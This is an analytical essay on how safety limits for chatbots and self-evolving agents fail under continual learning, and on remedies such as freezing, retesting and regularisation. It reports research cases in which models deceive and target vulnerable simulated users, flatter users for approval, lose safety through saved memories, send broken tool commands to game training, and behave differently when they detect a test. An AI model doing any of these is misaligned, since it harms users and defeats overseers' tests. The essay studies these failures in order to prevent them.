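No current instrument can reliably show whether a chatbot has shifted a person's values, how close that person is to a tipping point, or what offline skills they have lost. Nor can any reliably measure how AI has changed society's trust or resilience, since there is no world without AI to compare against. A limit written directly in these terms would be unenforceable today. A regulator worried about lost skills could instead require people in critical jobs to practise without AI and take regular tests, much as airlines test pilots on flying by hand.

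## Do limits hold when the system keeps learning from its users?

A limit on something easy to measure can still fail if the system keeps learning. If a company retrains a chatbot on its conversations with users, the chatbot and its users can change each other until both differ from what the company tested.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a mathematical theory of models that change the data they predict. In its example, a bank expects a customer to default on a loan and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the customer defaults and the bank retrains its model on the outcome, the default will look like evidence that such customers were risky all along.

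### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues asked when repeated retraining leads to a model that further retraining would leave unchanged. They call such a model performatively stable. Whether retraining gets there depends largely on sensitivity, meaning how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The sensitivity is at most ε if, for any two versions with settings θ and θ′,

$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

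*D*(θ) is the data that people produce when the company uses version θ. The left side measures the distance between the two sets of data as the least work needed to turn one into the other if they were piles of earth. When ε is small, people behave similarly under similar models.

Retraining settles on a single stable model, wherever it starts, if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here γ measures how sharply the model's error curves upwards around the best settings, and β limits how quickly the slope of that error can change. In the simplest cases both equal 1, so the sensitivity has to be below 1.

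For an example with invented numbers, let a score measure how much a chatbot agrees with its users. People who had never used it would want a score of 1, and each point of agreement in the last version makes them want *e* points more. The company trains every new version to give users what they now want:

$$\text{next} = 1 + e \times \text{last}$$

| Update, starting from 0 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1.2 |
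|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 5.37 |
| Eventually | Approaches 2 | Grows without end |

The chatbot's score can settle at an unsafe level. Suppose the chatbot becomes harmful at a score above 1.8. If *e* is 0.5, the first three versions stay within that limit and the fourth exceeds it, even though the scores are settling as the theory predicts. The stable score is 1/(1 − *e*), which is 2 when *e* is 0.5 and 10 when *e* is 0.9.

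*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how a company could estimate *e* by dividing the change from the latest update by the change from the update before it. In the right-hand column, this gives (3.64 − 2.2) / (2.2 − 1) = 1.2, so by the third version the company could tell that agreement would keep growing. The method assumes that *e* stays constant and that nothing else is changing what users want.

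A chatbot is a neural network, so its error doesn't curve upwards as neatly as the theorem requires. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can settle without that condition, under a different assumption about how the data respond. To apply either result to a real chatbot, a company would still have to find out how strongly its users react, so for now the theory is more useful for explaining how a limit could fail than for predicting when.

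### The test covered an earlier version

Most limits depend on a test of a particular version of the system. In the example with *e* at 0.5, the influence of the starting version halves with every update. A chatbot that started at 100 and one that started at 0 would be about 0.1 apart after ten updates. Even a perfect test of the original would then provide very little information about the version in use.

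OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT‑4o shows that a company can test a new version and still miss a problem. OpenAI often tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them in one model. The changes in this update included better use of memory, fresher data and the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have contributed to the model's sycophancy. OpenAI also evaluated the combined model but missed the problem because no release test measured sycophancy.

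The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. At the time, OpenAI had 500 million weekly users, and the model had the same default personality for all of them.

Researchers have seen larger changes in self-evolving agents, which improve by training on their own work, saving lessons in memory or writing new tools. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent collect strategies from ordinary software problems over three rounds. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. The share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

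How fast safety declined depended on how the agent learned. When Shao and colleagues trained models on tasks the models had generated themselves, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. A simulated customer-service agent with a memory stayed safe for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, its safety had collapsed because its memory now linked refunds with good ratings. A company that extrapolated from the first 50 rounds would not have predicted the collapse.

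*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar decline in agents that earned high rewards by breaking their rules, and finds that such behaviour could spread between agents. All these agents learned in test environments, often without real users. The experiments are good evidence that harmless-looking experience can undo safety training, but they don't show how quickly this happens in a commercial chatbot.

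### Users leave the range that the limit assumed

A guarantee can also stop holding while the model stays the same. The safety filter theorem, for example, applies only while people behave within the range the designer predicted.

The GPT‑4o update fits this pattern too. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user, although OpenAI also tested answers about topics such as suicide. By then, many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and constant agreement is riskier for someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than for someone fixing a spreadsheet. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The company wrote that AI and society had "co-evolved", but it gave no figures for the shift toward personal advice and didn't say how much of it ChatGPT had caused.

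Most tasks for Cursor's coding model, Composer, are still short, so Jackson and colleagues usually receive feedback within an hour. As the model takes on longer work, they expect users to return only every few hours or less often. A limit that relied on a person noticing mistakes within an hour would then no longer hold, even if every test score had improved.

The sensitivity may change because it depends on users. Suppose people become more attached to the chatbot in the earlier example, so *e* starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 with each update. The scores are then 1, 1.6, 2.12 and 2.70. A company that had measured *e* at launch would have expected the score to stay below 2. Measuring again wouldn't necessarily help. Hardt's two-update method, applied to the first three scores, gives 0.87 when the true figure is 0.7, and Hardt points out that the method breaks down when the effects vary over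 time.

### High scores on the wrong measure

A learning system can satisfy the measure behind a limit without serving its purpose. The theory of performative prediction explains why this is tempting.

Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model and the model with the lowest error can differ. In a version of their example, a listener chooses jazz over pop 70% of the time when a music service forecasts a 50% chance of jazz, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75% is stable, because it makes the true chance 75%. But a forecast of about 83% has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), even though it is wrong, because it raises the true chance to about 77% and so makes the listener's choice easier to predict.

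*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by Krueger and colleagues, calls the general problem auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing its users. Its incentive to do so is hidden if it behaves as though it had no such incentive, but a new algorithm or training method may reveal the incentive. A recommender's good record under one method is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under another.

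Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them, and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A test of such a model on 20 randomly chosen users would have about a two-in-three chance of including no vulnerable ones. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often this happens in practice.

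In Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would receive a heart emoji. Users give hearts to about one message in a thousand. The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

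| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training on hearts therefore taught the model to say goodbye more often. Both versions trained this way also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

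The lower-weight version shows that a company can reduce the damage by giving approval less influence, but its safety score fell about as much as the other version's. The model that predicted hearts sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people seldom reward a chatbot for turning them down. The biggest gains in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warmer manner could also make people more attached.

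Composer's training went wrong in a similar way. Cursor originally threw out examples in which the model sent an invalid command to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer then learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because examples with broken commands carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in a live product than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and won't tolerate them. This argument is convincing for code, which users can run, but much less so for flattery, which users may well reward.

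### When the limit itself changes behaviour

People often respond to a rule once they know what it measures. Perdomo and colleagues model loan applicants who alter their details to get a better credit score. If changing a detail by *d* costs an applicant *d*²/(2ε), and each unit of change improves the score by *w*, the applicant does best by changing it by ε*w*. Applicants therefore change a detail most when the cost is low (a large ε) and the bank gives the detail a lot of weight. A large ε also makes retraining less likely to settle, because ε helps to determine the sensitivity.

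The same could happen with a limit on reliance. Suppose a chatbot shows a tiresome reminder to anyone who opens the sources for fewer than 20% of its answers. Some users will start opening sources without reading them, so the recorded rate might rise from 15% to 40% while the amount of real checking stays the same. A company that trusted the new figure could conclude that its users had become more careful and relax the limit. Opening a link takes little effort, so it is a poor basis for a penalty. Occasionally planting an error for users to find would give a measure that is harder to fake, though it would annoy them.

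A limit can also make behaviour swing back and forth. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a high prediction always leads to a low outcome and a low prediction to a high one, so retraining alternates between high and low predictions forever. A company might cause a similar swing by turning reminders on after every month of heavy use and off after every month of light use.

Tests can change a model's behaviour as well. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said that the model can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and behaves differently when it does. A company that sets a limit on behaviour in tests may be limiting behaviour that users never see.

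### Four remedies

| Remedy | Failure it mainly addresses | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | The model changes after its test | Memory, tools and users keep changing | No improvements or repairs |
| Retest at each update | The model changes after its test | Harms that no test measures | Time, computing and new tests |
| Limit the rate of change | Model and users change faster than people can respond | Slow drift in one direction | Less accurate models and slower repairs |
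| Keep user approval out of training | The system learns to please instead of help | Approval returns through memory or release decisions | Lost information about what users need |

None of these would stop people from gaming a limit. To prevent that, a company needs a measure that is hard to fake, or a second measure that carries no penalty.

### Freezing the model

An AI system may keep learning after it is tested even if nobody retrains its model and the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) stay the same. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of seven language models fixed and let agents built on them save lessons from harmless tasks. They then gave the agents harmful tasks. With the saved lessons, agents built on all seven models were less safe on all three sets of tests. For example, the share of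 harmful web-browsing tasks carried out rose from 37% to 50% with GPT‑4o and from 17% to 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The lessons, rather than the longer prompts, caused the problem. In a second experiment, GPT‑4o's rate rose from 37% to 51% with the lessons, but only to 38% when Zhao and colleagues replaced them with extra instructions of the same length. The lessons described how to complete tasks but included little about when to refuse. Giving the agent more of them at a time made it less safe, and its safety didn't recover as it gained experience.

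Zhao and colleagues also gave the agent memories of refusing harmful tasks. It then carried out fewer harmful tasks but completed fewer harmless ones too. A company that wants to freeze a system would therefore have to freeze its memory and tools as well as its weights, and so give up features that people like.

It would also give up the benefits of learning. When Cursor trained its Tab model on users' responses, the new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Composer's real-time training raised the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

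A frozen model can also become inaccurate because people react to it. In the earlier example with *e* at 0.5, freezing the chatbot at a score of 1 leaves its users wanting 1.5. A cautious company may want that gap when the score measures agreement, but in a traffic forecast it would be a permanent error. A strict freeze would also have prevented OpenAI from repairing GPT‑4o, because a rollback is a change.

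### Testing every update

Cursor already tests Composer checkpoints before releasing them, but the tests have to be very reliable because there are so many checkpoints. Suppose one checkpoint in 100 is harmful and the tests miss one harmful checkpoint in ten. One checkpoint in 1,000 would then be harmful and still pass. A company that released a checkpoint every five hours would release about 1,750 a year, so it should expect one or two of them to be harmful.

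Change control plans also depend on retesting, which works well for a known harm with a clear pass mark. It failed with GPT‑4o because OpenAI hadn't written the right test. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or its testers' judgement. This is sensible because experts' unease is sometimes the only sign of a problem that nobody has learned to measure. But this promise would be hard to apply to Composer, because Cursor may replace a version of the model within hours.

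*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that developers should check safety when an agent's update takes effect and again when the agent reuses what it has stored. Suppose the customer-service agent saves a note that one customer was pleased with a refund. The note is true and harmless at that point, but it becomes a problem when the agent applies it to the next customer.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists two problems as unsolved. Several updates that are safe separately may not be safe together, and the system that evaluates safety may change along with the one it evaluates. If a company used its latest chatbot to grade each new version for flattery, a gradual rise in flattery could make the grader more lenient too. Keeping an old grader and a fixed set of human-graded conversations would reveal some of this drift, although old tests become less relevant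 as users change.

### Slowing the change

A company could instead limit how much a model may change in each update. This gives people longer to notice harm, but it doesn't limit the total change. In the example with *e* at 1.2, the score passes the harmful level of 1.8 at the second update without a limit. If the company allows a rise of at most 0.2 per update, the score still reaches 1.8 at the ninth.

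It works better to pull every version back towards a fixed point. Hardt does this with regularisation, a penalty that grows with the size of the model's predictions. With a penalty strength of δ, the example becomes

$$\text{next} = \frac{1 + e \times \text{last}}{1 + \delta}$$

If *e* is 1.2 and δ is 1, the score now settles at 1.25, below the harmful level, instead of growing without end. Hardt proves that a strong enough penalty makes retraining settle no matter how strongly people react, as long as their reaction is positive (more of something makes them want more of it) and some part of what they want doesn't depend on the model.

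The penalty makes the model less accurate. When the chatbot settles at 1.25, its users want 2.5, so it gives them only half of what they want. Hardt points out that the penalty changes the size of the predictions but, in the basic case, keeps their order. A service that only ranks songs would therefore be unaffected, while one that forecasts how long people will listen would be badly wrong. The proof also relies on the part of people's wants that doesn't depend on the model. If years of recommendations have changed a listener's underlying taste, the retrained model will follow the changed taste.

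*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies a similar idea to the safety of language models. It defines a measure of how far a model's safety has drifted during training and sets a tolerance for that drift at every step, not just at the end. Enforcing this tolerance directly takes a lot of computation, so the method instead filters out the training examples that cause the most drift. It can only limit drift that its measure detects.

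Staying close to an earlier model doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Han and colleagues penalised their chatbot for moving far from its starting model, and it still learned to say goodbye too often. A small change can do a lot of harm if training concentrates it where approval is easiest to get.

Fresh data can also keep a model from drifting. Hardt considers a language model that learns partly from its own output and partly from an independent source that doesn't change. If 20% of the data in each round comes from that source, the model's distance from it shrinks by a fifth each round, and about 11% of the original distance remains after ten rounds. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) makes the stronger claim that groups of AI agents can't keep evolving in complete isolation without losing some of their safety. A chatbot isn't isolated, because people keep supplying new data. But data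 from people who have used it for years are only partly independent of it, so a company would also need data from people who haven't.

### Keeping approval out of training

Removing approval from training would remove this particular incentive to please people instead of helping them. Meta's experiment gives the best evidence for this remedy. The three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, and helpfulness fell further as that weight rose.

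Ending learning from users would also remove useful information. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and Han and colleagues argue that paid experts may not share ordinary users' priorities. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that learns from users' replies, such as corrections, and reports that training on raw conversations made models better at following instructions. It also warns that these replies may encourage evasive or misleading behaviour in the model, and that the method can't distinguish good signals from malicious ones.

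Approval can still influence a system without retraining. The customer-service agent learned to give refunds from ratings stored in its memory. To reduce this kind of problem, Shao and colleagues told agents to treat their memories as references and decide independently, which cut the average rate of unsafe actions from 71.8% to 51.4%. The rate had been zero without any memories.

User approval also shapes a system when a company chooses which version to release. OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT‑4o partly because the users who tried it liked it. If a company trained ten versions without user feedback and always released the most popular, it would still be selecting for whatever pleases people, only more slowly. Han and colleagues found that their model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in real hearts across ten earlier versions, and suggested using it to block releases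 that users would like less. They add that a company should combine this with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, since hearts mostly reflect a positive tone.

As a compromise, they also suggest that future work reward hearts only when a reply already scores highly for helpfulness. The training in the experiment added the scores, so enough hearts could make up for a less helpful answer. A minimum score for helpfulness would prevent this, and a company could set a similar minimum for safety. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) raises the same question for any model that keeps learning from new preferences, because a reply that people have come to prefer may violate an older safety rule. For a limit to hold, the rule has to take priority over those preferences, and the company has to enforce it with a test that doesn't depend on what users currently like.
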